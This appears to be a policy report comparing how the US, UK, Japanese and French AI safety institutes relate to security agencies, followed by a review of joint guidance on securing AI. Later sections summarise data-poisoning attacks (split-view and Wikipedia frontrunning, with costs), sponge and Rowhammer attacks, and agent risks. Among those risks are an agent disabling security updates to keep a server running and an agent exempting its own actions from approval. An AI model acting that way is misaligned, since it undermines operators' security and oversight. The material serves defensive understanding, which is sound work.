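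*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what this leaves unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters to AISI because the White House's September request to keep new models from British testers may have been a one-off decision, or may have followed a rule in the framework that AISI cannot read.

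### How voluntary the process is

A Commerce Department directive soon tested the order's promise not to create a licence. On June 12, ten days after the signing, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent Anthropic the directive, which led the company to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide within ninety minutes. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, BIS relied on an export-control power that no one had used before to control access to an AI model. Mythos 5 returned first only to "trusted partners" that government agencies chose, and BIS lifted the controls on June 30.

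OpenAI then confirmed on June 26 that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer the GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the federal government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

Critics on both sides of American politics concluded that the government now licenses frontier models in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) treated the two cases as confirming an earlier warning that the order would create "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published after the framework was complete, called it voluntary "in name only".

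BIS used a power separate from the order, and Anthropic complied within ninety minutes, long before a court could have examined the matter. The legal publication Just Security had argued in June, perhaps correctly, that the administration could not lawfully require permits under the order, because the order cites no statute that would allow this, and that courts would quickly stop an attempt without one.

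The June cases came before the framework was finished, so they don't prove that the framework itself is compulsory. But they change what it means for a company to volunteer, because a developer that declines a test now knows that the government has been willing to take a model off the market by other means. None of the three agencies (NIST, the NSA and CISA) issued the June directive, so the published division of work among them leaves out the agency that has acted most forcefully.

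### The White House task force and CISA's absence

On October 4, 2026, after meeting with the leaders of the largest AI companies, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force". The director of national intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection and competition, would lead it (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its job is to "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with infrastructure organisations, AI companies and civil society groups, according to the president's post (quoted in Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). The group adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

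CISA was missing from the announcement. It was still missing from public discussion of the task force a month later, when Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that experts were concerned the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators. CISA already advises the hospitals, utilities and local governments that the task force wants to reach, and it receives their reports of attacks. Officials who have never worked with a small water company may not know whom to call there or what its two or three technicians can do in a week.

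The White House has described the task force as a coordinator, which could leave the daily work to CISA. But if the task force makes plans without involving CISA, it may ask for things the agency cannot deliver, especially now that CISA has fewer people. About 1,000 employees, close to a third of the staff, left CISA in the first months of Trump's second term. The administration's budget request for the 2026 fiscal year then proposed cutting the agency's funding by $495 million and eliminating 1,083 of its 3,732 positions, though Congress does not have to accept the request.

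Others want CISA to do more. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026) described a report proposing that CISA be the lead agency for protecting AI models and data centres from cyber attacks. CISA would take on this sector after losing many of the staff responsible for its existing ones.

On November 12, the task force discussed how to encourage infrastructure providers to describe AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). This problem is close to CISA's usual work. A power company, for example, may hesitate to report a break-in if a customer or regulator could later use the report against it.

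The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which has the same initials as the agency, already deals with part of this problem. It protects companies from some legal claims when they share information about threats. The law lapsed for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025, and Congress has since renewed it through short extensions. The latest ends in December 2026, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026). If the law lapses again, companies will have more reason to withhold information just as the task force is asking for it, and CISA's involvement would not solve that.

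### Who runs the institute

The administration also planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information that Reuters relayed on October 12 in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A senior Commerce official said that six months earlier, which would have been before the executive order, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the institute.

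In November the Associated Press wrote that the White House had asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. PBS News carried the story, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), under a headline about concerns over the institute's independence. An informal arrangement can be harder to check than a formal transfer, because no document shows who gave an instruction or approved a result.

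These reports suggest that power did not simply pass from NIST to the NSA. Cairncross has a consulting role in both designing the benchmark and deciding which models are covered. His office refused to release the framework documents, and he would also supervise senior staff of the institute. There is a case for this, because someone has to settle disagreements between agencies, and White House support could give a very small institute more influence. But if the same office helps set the rules, supervises the testers and decides what the public may read, there are few ways for a politically inconvenient test result to reach the public.

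### An NSA lead or an institute lead

The NSA has advantages in judging how dangerous a model's hacking ability is, because its specialists know which techniques foreign states already have and so whether a model adds anything. If a model breaks into a simulated office network by a method that looks new and alarming to a civilian tester, an NSA analyst may recognise it as one that several governments have used for years. The analyst may also see that another, seemingly unremarkable result would defeat a defence that many agencies rely on. NSA analysts could also build test tasks from real operations, though CAISI couldn't publish those tasks and might not be allowed to see them.

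The NSA also spies, which makes it an awkward choice. Access to an unreleased model for up to 30 days could help the agency find flaws in foreign systems before the makers of those systems, or most American defenders, could use the same model. The order requires appropriate rules on how the government may use a model, but the public cannot read them.

An NSA test is also narrow, because the order's benchmark measures only hacking ability, whereas TRAINS covers chemical, biological and nuclear risks as well. A model that is mediocre at breaking into computers but unusually good at designing poisons might never become a covered frontier model. Someone else has to test for that ability, and the institute can still do work of this kind, such as DualChem.

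The argument for having CAISI lead starts with the fact that developers have voluntarily given it models since 2024, often with the safeguards removed. The James Madison Institute, a think tank, used this record to argue that companies could show models with significant new abilities to CAISI a few weeks before release, without a new law. It also warned that even a well-intended government checkpoint for models would become a tool of political power. The record is good evidence that developers trust CAISI, but weaker evidence that they would distrust the NSA, since several of them may already work with it under unpublished agreements.

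An institute can also work openly, as AISI does, which lets a company that disagrees with a result point to the step it thinks is wrong. If the benchmark is classified, only people with security clearances can dispute a result this way. Levi and colleagues advised developers to prepare for this by obtaining clearances for their staff, which is easier for a large company than for a start-up or a group of volunteers.

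At present, though, this advantage is largely theoretical. The institute cannot publish its reports on leading models, has no permanent leader and answers informally to the White House, so it offers little of the openness that would justify putting it in charge. Moving the final decision from the NSA back to NIST would achieve little unless the institute could also publish again.

The best division is probably close to the one TRAINS began with. The NSA would supply the threat knowledge and the secret tasks, CISA would explain what real networks can withstand, and the institute would run the tests and publish the methods that don't need to be secret. The NSA's director could still decide whether a model's hacking ability has passed the threshold, since that judgement depends heavily on intelligence. The order allows much of this, because it lets the government share its assessments with "AI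 developers and researchers as appropriate" and does not require the framework to be secret.

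## Institutes set up inside or around security bodies in Japan and France

Britain and the United States built their AI institutes outside their cyber security agencies and then had to connect the two. Japan placed its institute, J-AISI, inside the IPA, a public body that already did security work. France formed its institute by grouping existing organisations, including its cyber security agency, ANSSI. Either design could reduce handovers between testers and security specialists, because they would already share managers or a committee. But the benefit depends on which security body is involved. The IPA advises companies and trains engineers, while a different organisation leads Japan's cyber defence.

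### The IPA's security work

The IPA was founded in 1970 to promote Japan's software industry, and it still runs the national examinations for IT engineers. Security is now a large part of its work. Anyone who finds a vulnerability in software used in Japan can report it to the IPA, which checks the report and passes it to JPCERT/CC, an independent coordination centre. JPCERT/CC contacts the software's maker and agrees on a publication date. The two organisations then describe the flaw and any fix in a public database, Japan Vulnerability Notes. If the flaw is in a website, the IPA contacts the site's operator directly.

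The IPA also issues alerts about urgent vulnerabilities and certifies the security of IT products. An approved laboratory tests each product, such as an office printer, against an international standard called the Common Criteria, and the IPA reviews the findings. Since 2025 the IPA has also run a simpler labelling scheme for connected devices such as home routers. Its Industrial Cyber Security Center gives a year of training to engineers from power companies, railways and factories.

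Japan's closest counterpart to the NCSC, however, is the National Cybersecurity Office (NCO), which is part of the Cabinet Secretariat and replaced an older centre, NISC, in July 2025. An alert that the NCO and eight other government bodies sent to infrastructure operators on May 18, 2026 shows how the NCO's role differs from the IPA's. The alert, *AI 性能の高度化を踏まえたサイバーセキュリティ対策の強化について* (National Cybersecurity Office, 2026), asked operators to report incidents and early warning signs to the NCO through the ministries that supervise them. The IPA did not sign the alert, which mentions it as a provider of training and as co-author, with the economy ministry, of security guidelines for company managers.

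### J-AISI inside the IPA

Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced J-AISI in December 2023, and it opened two months later. Using an existing organisation presumably helped the government move quickly, since it needed no law to create a new one. NISC's *サイバーセキュリティ２０２４（案）の概要* (2024), a draft of that year's national cyber security plan, lists J-AISI's creation under the strengthening of the IPA, next to a new capacity to analyse cyber attack trends and geopolitical information. The government therefore saw the institute partly as an addition to its cyber security work.

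An organisation chart that J-AISI presented in mid-2024 puts its secretariat in the IPA's Digital Infrastructure Center, which deals with data and software engineering. The IPA staff who handle vulnerabilities work elsewhere in the agency. The head of the center was also J-AISI's secretary general. Some staff still have two jobs. *AI-IRS* (Nimura, 2026) lists Nimura as chief researcher and technology lead at J-AISI and as a member of the AI System Group in the same IPA center. Sharing staff gives a small institute engineers it could not easily hire, but those engineers also have other work.

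The IPA provides the secretariat but does not set J-AISI's direction. A council of ministries and agencies, led by the Cabinet Office, decides government policy for the institute. A steering committee under J-AISI's executive director, Akiko Murakami, then reviews the institute's projects. NISC had a seat on the council from the start, and the NCO inherited it. The National Security Secretariat, the police and the ministries for defence, foreign affairs, education and the economy are also members. The health, agriculture and land ministries joined later. The lead authority for cyber defence therefore has a say in J-AISI's work, but it is one of more than a dozen members, most of which have other priorities.

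In 2024, the secretariat of the Japan AI Safety Institute had five teams: strategy, frameworks, technology, security and standards. By March 2026 it had added a sixth, which studied how businesses use AI. On July 1, 2026, the institute listed only three: strategy and planning, evaluation and research, and security. The new Evaluation and Research Team reflects a decision to move from writing guides towards testing models.

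The Security Team remained through both changes, although its official duties narrowed at first. In 2024 they included considering security measures for AI and supporting the use of AI against security incidents. By January 2025 they consisted of surveys and technical coordination with foreign bodies, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025). Neither description includes attacking a frontier model to see what it can do.

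### What J-AISI has produced on security

J-AISI's first security publications were surveys it conducted with the IPA. Two came out in May 2024, one on how Americans perceived security threats from AI and the other on the risks of using AI. A third, in December, covered AI's risks to elections. The surveys drew on the IPA's experience of studying threats and advising companies, and did not require access to unreleased models.

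The red-teaming guide of September 2024 is more practical and explains to companies that develop or supply AI systems how to run a red-teaming exercise, including who should take part, when to test and how to turn the results into improvements. J-AISI then tried the method on a prototype AI system, and in March 2025 it added detailed procedures and sample reports to the guide, which can be more useful than general principles to companies new to red teaming.

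Also in March 2025, J-AISI published a study of known attacks on AI systems, which it had collected mainly from academic papers. Murakami (2026), in *JAI-Trust*, shows eleven types of attack on a diagram of an AI system, each at the point where it takes effect. Some, such as data poisoning, happen during development, and others happen while the system is in use. In a sponge attack, for instance, the attacker sends inputs that force the model to do as much computation as possible, which makes it slow and expensive to run. A Rowhammer attack targets the hardware by accessing one part of a memory chip so often that stored values in neighbouring parts change. The communications ministry used the study as reference material for its own expert group on AI security, so the study had some influence on policy.

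J-AISI has also held four meetings on AI security with experts from industry, government and universities. Eleven IT industry groups joined from the second meeting on. According to J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), the meetings were partly meant to clarify what "AI security" covers, because the term still had no consistent definition. J-AISI invited Japanese security companies to a red-teaming competition in Singapore in January 2026 and published a framework for responding to AI incidents the same month.

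The IPA hosts the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) but contributes less specialist work than that role might suggest. J-AISI's *Introduction to AI safety initiatives on the J-AISI Partnership* (September 2025) listed twenty projects from five partner organisations. Three came from the IPA, on data quality, digital skills and trends in AI security, and only the last was about security. The National Institute of Informatics, a research institute, contributed six, including one with J-AISI on automated red teaming, in which one language model attacks another over several turns of conversation. For technical research, J-AISI seems to depend at least as much on its other partners as on the IPA.

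### Project YATA-Shield

Japan responded to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, with a package of measures called Project YATA-Shield. Ministries and agencies adopted it on May 18 at their first joint meeting on AI-related cyber risks, according to Sakamaki's *Japan issues cybersecurity measures in response to Mythos, frontier AI threats* (2026). Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Strengthen Cyber Defense for Critical Infrastructure* (2026) that the package covered infrastructure operators in 15 sectors, including telecommunications, finance and medicine.

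NCO slides in *対策パッケージ(Project YATA-Shield)及び関係機関への注意喚起*, a document from Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, explain Project YATA-Shield's name. YATA stands for "Yielding Advanced Threat Awareness with AI" and alludes to the Yata no Kagami, a sacred mirror in Japanese tradition, because the project is meant to give an accurate picture of the threat.

The package has two parts. The first covers finding and fixing vulnerabilities through closer work with foreign governments and large technology companies, warnings to software makers, new technology, and the use of advanced AI for defence. The second helps government bodies and infrastructure operators protect themselves, starting with the financial sector. Software makers should use AI to find flaws before release and send customers fixes quickly afterwards. Operators should install those fixes promptly and prepare for incidents.

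J-AISI's role in the published outline is a single item in the first part, "technical support by AISI, etc." The outline does not specify the kind of support or who would receive it. In Adnkronos' interview *Japan's Mythos Response "Must Involve Big Tech"*, Masaaki Taira, the ruling party's cyber policy chief, said that the NCO and J-AISI would support the Financial Services Agency, which supervises banks.

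The alert of May 18 shows that Japan had little testing of its own to draw on. The NCO cited AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview to persuade operators that basic measures such as regular updates and access control still matter. It cited CISA for advice on keeping essential services running while cut off from outside networks. It did not cite any test by J-AISI. Reusing a British result is sensible, but it leaves Japan dependent on what AISI chooses to test and publish, and AISI is unlikely to test whether a model can attack software that only Japanese companies use.

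The NCO has kept the main operational role. When Japan was about to gain access to Mythos, the NCO was to work with companies to fix their software, according to Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence*. In August the head of the NCO, National Cyber Director Yoichi Iida, called it "inevitable" that Japan would use advanced AI in its cyber defence (The Star's *Japan eyes using cutting-edge AI under preemptive cyber defence policy* (2026)).

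YATA-Shield has become a lasting part of Japanese policy. On July 31, 2026, the government made it one of two top priorities in its annual cyber security plan (Shimizu and Ishikawa, 2026, *サイバーセキュリティ戦略本部、「重要インフラのサイバーセキュリティ対策のための統一基準」等を決定*). The other priority, cyber security as part of Japan's growth strategy, includes drastically strengthening J-AISI.

### The plan to start testing

The Japanese Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (April 2026), a draft plan for strengthening J-AISI, said that the institute had not analysed models for national security or cyber security risks, such as backdoors or deliberate malfunctions. It also said that J-AISI lacked the staff and equipment to build evaluation tools or run evaluations itself, and so had mostly written guides for companies.

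J-AISI reports that it developed an AI safety evaluation tool and released the source code in September 2025. The Cabinet Office, however, mentions a tool, probably the same one, that outside companies including NEC built and J-AISI published under its own name. J-AISI has also taken part in joint test exercises with foreign institutes, but this work falls far short of testing whether an unreleased model can break into a company's network.

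J-AISI's agreements with developers are also weaker. In October 2025 it signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic on sharing information about evaluations, developing tools and benchmarks, and discussing future technology. The main terms the government listed do not include access to models before release. A committee of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party wants developers to start asking J-AISI to test models before release.

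The Japanese government gave J-AISI ¥380 million in the supplementary budget for the 2024 fiscal year. In the next year's supplementary budget, it set aside ¥8.8 billion to strengthen the institute, about 23 times as much. The new money is for evaluation methods, computing power and a dedicated test environment. It also covers guidelines on AI agents, research on robots that work alongside people, and studies on how to test frontier models before release.

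J-AISI's staff is due to grow from about 30 people to 60 in the 2026 fiscal year and to 100 by the 2028 fiscal year. That would be half of Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's goal of 200, which is the size of AISI. To speed this up, the Cabinet Office asked ministries to lend J-AISI 13 officials for one or two years each. Three of them would work on AI security and national security.

Testing is supposed to begin once the environment is ready. The Cabinet Office wants J-AISI to assess whether someone could misuse a new frontier model to cause serious harm, starting with models from companies that have signed memoranda. The examples in its timetable are chemical and biological weapons, deepfakes and copyright infringement. Hacking is not listed, but the list is open-ended, and another part of the plan assigns J-AISI to track AI-driven attacks and defences.

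The plan would also link J-AISI more closely with the NCO, the country's lead cyber authority. J-AISI would collect information about AI incidents, including foreign ones that existing reporting channels miss, and share it with the NCO, the National Security Secretariat and the defence and economy ministries. The government was still working out how to do this more than two years after J-AISI opened, so a seat on the council had evidently not been enough to create a working channel to the NCO.

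### France's INESIA

At the end of January 2025, shortly before the AI Action Summit in Paris, the French government announced the National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of Artificial Intelligence (INESIA, from its French initials). It groups four existing bodies rather than sitting inside a single host, and it has no legal identity of its own. Murakami lists it as France's equivalent of an AI institute.

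ANSSI, the national cyber security agency, is one of the four. Inria is a public research institute for computer science. The Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE) tests products and has evaluated AI systems. The Pôle d'expertise de la régulation numérique (PEReN) is a government team of data scientists who help regulators examine digital platforms. Together, the four cover much of what an AI institute needs, including knowledge of attacks, research, testing and the technical side of regulation.

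Two government departments steer INESIA. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN) coordinates security policy for the prime minister, and the Directorate General for Enterprise is the economy ministry's department for industrial policy. INESIA's initial programme was to analyse systemic risks to national security, support the regulation of AI, and evaluate the performance and reliability of models.

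ANSSI has a stronger position in INESIA than the NCO has in the J-AISI arrangement. It is one of four members, and its parent body, the SGDSN, helps decide what the group works on. ANSSI already defends government networks, advises operators of essential services and certifies security products. If one of its partners found that a model could get past a common defence, ANSSI could act on the result through the channels it uses for other threats.

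France also avoids one of the problems with giving this work to GCHQ or the NSA, because ANSSI is a defensive agency and a separate service handles foreign intelligence. The separation is not complete, however, since the SGDSN works with the intelligence services.

The drawback is that INESIA depends on its members. Without a legal identity, it generally cannot hire staff or sign an agreement with a developer, so a member or a ministry has to do so on its behalf. Each member also has its own budget and priorities. ANSSI might want to test a new model's hacking ability the same week that LNE's engineers are busy with a contract for a manufacturer. A steering committee can settle such a conflict only if it meets in time.

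Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models, including the largest, and can demand information from them. INESIA can supply expertise to regulators but is not the regulator itself. Japan's Cabinet Office treats France as part of a European model based on the AI Act and market rules, in contrast to the British and American practice of building testing ability inside government. That description fits INESIA's work on regulation but omits its connection to national security, which distinguishes the French design.

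### How the designs compare

The best comparable evidence is for Japan, Britain and the United States. The budget figures come from Japan's Cabinet Office and are only a rough guide because they cover different kinds of funding.

| | J-AISI | AISI | The US institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Inside the IPA, which is not the lead cyber authority | Government department, separate from the NCSC | Inside NIST, separate from the NSA and CISA |
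| Staff (J-AISI's count, March 2026) | About 30 | About 200 | About 60 |
| Early funding | ¥380 million (2024 supplementary budget) | £100 million, or about ¥20 billion (initial budget) | $10 million, or about ¥1.5 billion (2024 budget) |
| Testing of frontier models | No cyber or national security analysis by April 2026 | More than 30 models by the end of 2025 | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |

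Using existing bodies helped Japan and France start quickly, but J-AISI reports that its layers of governance make it difficult to respond promptly. It calls itself a "virtual organization" whose many members follow different rules for handling information. It described almost the same problem in February 2025 and March 2026. In *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応（AISIの機能強化、AIサミットについて）*, Japan's Cabinet Office describes how it transferred J-AISI's new funding to the economy ministry, which would then pass it to the IPA. The IPA's pay rules also needed changing before J-AISI could offer specialists higher salaries.

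The Cabinet Office may take joint responsibility for J-AISI, the IPA's institute, and this would require a change in the law. The change could make the institute's funding more stable and more direct. It would also give the institute another official supervisor, so it would speed up decisions only if the ministries agreed on who has the final say.

**Independence.** The Cabinet Office describes J-AISI as a neutral third party that checks AI safety. But J-AISI's stated purpose includes making Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI, and its host belongs to the ministry that promotes Japanese industry. A poor test result for a Japanese developer would put those aims in conflict. Murakami is also a senior executive at Sompo, an insurance group. His position there brings business experience and some distance from the civil service, but J-AISI would need clear rules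 for any evaluation that affects Sompo's interests. INESIA has a similar tension because one of its two steering departments promotes industry and the other is responsible for security.

Japan's Cabinet Office attributes J-AISI's lack of testing to a shortage of staff and money, but that can't be the whole explanation. The American institute completed dozens of evaluations with only about twice the staff, and its agreements with developers gave it models to test. J-AISI stated in 2024 that it was "not an R&D organization", so it did not set out to do the same work. More staff will help only if J-AISI gets similar access to models.

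J-AISI has never been part of the organisation that runs Japan's cyber defence, and it started out in the IPA's data and software center. Japan has therefore not really tried the closest form of hosting an institute in a security body, and its experience does not prove that such hosting is a mistake. France comes nearer to that form with ANSSI. The planned incident-sharing arrangement between J-AISI and the NCO would probably do more for cyber defence than closer ties between J-AISI and its host.

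## Writing joint guidance on securing AI systems

In November 2023, cyber security agencies from Britain, the United States, Japan and France signed the same advice on how to build AI systems that resist attack, even though the agencies fit into their governments differently. Smaller groups of agencies later published three more guides, on running AI systems, protecting their data and using AI agents. No AI institute signed any of the four documents, although the institutes study many of the same weaknesses.

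### How agencies produce a joint document

One agency usually leads the drafting, and others comment on the text and agree to put their names on it. The finished document rarely shows who contributed what. The NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) lists seven agencies as authors, but a CISA notice published at the same time, *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), describes the NSA's AI Security Center as the publisher and the other six agencies as collaborators.

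American agencies also use the term "co-sealing" for adding an official seal to a document to endorse it. An agency can co-seal advice that its staff did not help write. CISA (2023) reported that 23 organisations co-sealed the November 2023 guidelines.

Joint guidance can reflect the law and politics of the lead agency's country. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) takes its definition of AI from American law, and its passage on statistical bias quotes President Trump's order that government AI be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Three of the six agencies that signed the guidance are from Australia, Britain and New Zealand, where neither the law nor the order applies.

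Joint guidance saves work for its readers and for smaller agencies. A software company that sells in ten countries can follow one set of advice, and a country with few AI specialists can endorse guidance it would have struggled to write alone. The drawback is that the wording has to suit everyone. The 2023 guidelines often recommend "appropriate" checks, controls or restrictions without defining them, so a company could claim to follow much of the advice without changing anything.

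All four documents are voluntary. The NCSC and its partners provided the 2023 guidelines "as is" and accepted no liability for harm from their use, except where the law requires it. Such advice becomes harder to ignore when a standards body turns it into numbered requirements or a customer writes it into a contract. If a city council will buy a chatbot only from a supplier that meets the requirements, for example, the supplier has a commercial reason to meet them.

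### The 2023 guidelines for developers

The NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* has 23 signatories from 18 countries, including the NCSC itself and CISA. ANSSI signed for France, and Japan had two signatories, the cyber security centre NISC and the Cabinet Office's science and technology secretariat. The NCSC also acknowledged contributions from 17 companies and research groups, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The British and American AI institutes are not among the signatories, which is not surprising because they were only weeks old.

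The guidelines are mainly for providers, including companies that build products on someone else's model. A start-up that pays for access to a language model and uses it to build and sell a tax advice tool is a provider, even though it didn't train the model. The agencies want providers to take responsibility for their customers' security, because customers usually can't see enough of an AI system to judge its risks. A provider that cannot remove a risk should tell customers about it and explain how to use the product securely.

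AI companies helped with the guidelines and had an interest in weak advice, since they would have to do much of this work, but the advice on responsibility, at least, was not weak.

The advice covers design, development, deployment and operation. Designers should work out who might attack the system and what would happen if an attack succeeded. They should also ask whether the task needs AI, and whether a simpler model would be easier to understand and check. The agencies tell developers to treat a model from another organisation as untrusted code, because loading a model file can let an attacker run commands on the computer. Developers should scan such files and open them in isolation.

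Before release, the provider should test the system's security, for instance by red teaming, and tell users about its known limitations. It should also publish a cryptographic hash of the model, which is a short code calculated from the model file. The code changes if anyone alters the file, so customers can use it to check that they have the genuine model. After release, the provider should log what goes into the system, watch for changes in its behaviour and treat a major update as a new version that needs testing again.

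Most of the advice in the guidelines is ordinary software security applied to a new kind of product. The NCSC intended this, and aligned the guidelines with its own earlier advice on software development and with NIST's, so a company with a competent security team can start without learning a new discipline.

### Guidance on running AI systems and protecting their data

The April 2024 deployment guidance expands on the later parts of the 2023 guidelines, for organisations that run a model someone else developed. It applies to models on an organisation's own computers or in a private cloud, especially where the threat is high, so it does not cover, for example, a dental practice that subscribes to an online chatbot. The NSA (2024) said it was intended for owners of national security systems and defence companies. It was the first publication from the NSA's AI Security Center, and the NSA wrote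 it with CISA, the FBI and the Australian, British, Canadian and New Zealand cyber security agencies.

The agencies advise these organisations to obtain a threat model from the developer and to consider their security needs when they negotiate the contract. The person accountable for the organisation's overall cyber security should also be accountable for the AI system, so that the data science team and the security team don't each leave it to the other. Staff should inspect a downloaded model in a separate, secure zone before moving it to the main network.

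Once the model is running, the organisation should restrict access to its weights. The agencies recommend two-person control, under which nobody can reach the weights alone. They also recommend hiring outside specialists to try to break in, and running a full evaluation before switching to a new version of the model. If the new version causes problems, staff should be able to restore the last working one quickly.

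The NSA's AI Security Center also led the May 2025 guidance on data security, with the same partners except Canada. It recommends ten general practices, such as encrypting data, recording where it came from and deleting it securely. It is more specific about data poisoning, describing two cheap attacks on data that developers collect from the web.

Split-view poisoning exploits the fact that some large collections of training images are lists of web addresses. When a website's domain registration expires, an attacker can buy the domain and replace the images, and developers who download the collection later get the attacker's versions. Citing research from 2023, the agencies say that gaining enough control for an effective attack typically costs about $1,000, and as little as $60 for one collection. As an inexpensive defence, whoever compiles the list can store a hash for each image, and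 developers can discard any download that no longer matches.

Frontrunning poisoning exploits timing. Wikipedia publishes a downloadable copy of its pages twice a month, on predictable dates. An attacker can insert false material just before Wikipedia makes the copy, leaving volunteers no time to remove it. The agencies cite an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. They suggest that Wikipedia copy its pages in random order or freeze edits long enough for a review.

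Both examples show what the attacker does, what the attack costs and how to stop it, which is more useful to an engineer than a general request for appropriate controls. The advice on recognising an attack after deployment is weaker. The agencies suggest that a gradual change in a model's performance probably comes from natural changes in its input data, while an abrupt one more likely comes from an attacker. A patient attacker could defeat that test by making small changes over several months.

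### The 2026 guidance on AI agents

On May 1, 2026, CISA (2026) announced new guidance on AI agents. The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with CISA, the NSA and the British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies. The FBI had signed the three earlier documents but is not a co-author of this one.

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that do not involve sensitive information, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest looking for other solutions first. For example, a company could stop producing a weekly report that nobody reads instead of having an agent compile it.

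The guidance sorts the dangers into five groups: excessive privileges, poor design, unexpected behaviour, connections between components, and unclear accountability. In one example of excessive privileges, a company lets a procurement agent read contracts, send email and use the financial systems, and checks these permissions only once, at the start. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses and inherits the agent's access. The attacker can then change contracts and approve payments, and in the company's records these actions look like the trusted agent's normal work.

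The recommended defences resemble the close supervision of a new employee. Each agent should have its own verifiable identity, access only to what its task requires, and passwords or keys that expire when the task ends. The company should start the agent on a narrow job and widen it only after seeing how the agent performs. A person should approve actions that are damaging or hard to reverse, such as deleting important records. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because an agent could exempt its own actions.

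Agents also create problems that do not arise when supervising employees. An agent told to maximise the time a server is running might turn off security updates because installing them requires a restart. Several agents working together can pass an error along until nobody can tell which one made it. The agencies recommend keeping a shared log of all exchanges between agents and advise against letting agents alter it. They acknowledge that the log can become so long and repetitive that people struggle to find anything useful in it.

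### From British advice to a European standard

The British government built on the 2023 guidelines with a code of practice. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which then housed AISI, consulted on the code between May and August 2024. It published the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on January 31, 2025, with input from the NCSC. From the start, DSIT planned to submit the code to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), one of three bodies the European Union recognises as setting European standards.

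The code has 13 principles, each containing numbered provisions in which "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The code is voluntary, but a company that claims to follow it has to meet every applicable "shall" provision. These provisions are easier to check than the earlier advice. For example, the 2023 guidelines called for "appropriate restrictions" on what an AI component can do to other systems. Under the code, developers and operators shall grant an AI system only the permissions it needs to function, and shall assess the risk of each permission.

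The code also assigns duties to particular groups. A hospital that installs a supplier's chatbot is a "system operator", the supplier is a "developer", and whoever controls the patient data is a "data custodian". One organisation can have several roles. Under the code, developers that train on public data must record where it came from, ideally with the web address and date, so they can later check whether a reported poisoning attack affected them. The code also covers the secure disposal of old models and data, a final stage that the 2023 guidelines lacked.

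DSIT commissioned John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the software company Kainos, to write a guide showing what the code's provisions mean in practice. Officials from DSIT and the NCSC reviewed each draft. *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* applies the provisions to cases such as a council's chatbot for planning applications and a law firm that combines an openly available model with confidential files. It does not explain how to verify that an organisation complies, which Sotiropoulos left to standards bodies and certification firms.

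In April 2025, ETSI turned the code into a technical specification, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). It then put the text through the procedure for full European standards, in which national standards bodies from more than 30 countries gather comments. The resulting standard, EN 304 223, came out in December 2025, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, and ETSI (2026) announced it on January 14. It keeps the code's 13 principles and five stages.

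A standard can reach companies that don't read government blog posts. In *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, written for DSIT, Hall says organisations can refer to EN 304 223 in their internal policies, procurement and requirements for suppliers. A bank's contracts could, for instance, require every supplier of AI software to meet the standard and send evidence once a year. The bank could then enforce that requirement, although the standard itself is voluntary.

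The standard's relationship to European law is less direct. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) says it is suited to supporting the cyber security provisions of the EU's AI Act, and ETSI has mapped the standard's requirements to the Act. But the Estonian edition lists no directive or regulation linked to the standard, and a separate European committee is writing the standards that will underpin the Act. A company that meets EN 304 223 will be better prepared for the Act but may not have met its legal duties.

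The standard, EN 304 223, came out just over two years after the first guidelines, which is probably quick for an international standard but slow for AI. Its general requirements also apply to agents, but the six agencies published much more detailed advice on agents less than five months later. A buyer who wants a supplier to follow that advice too would have to add it to the contract separately.

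### NIST's profile and control overlays

NIST has been working on two documents that would fit AI into security frameworks American organisations already use. One is the Cyber AI Profile, published as a preliminary draft in December 2025, which applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks carried out with AI, whereas the joint guidance deals almost entirely with the first. ETSI has mapped EN 304 223 to the profile, so a company that follows one can see how much of the other it already covers.

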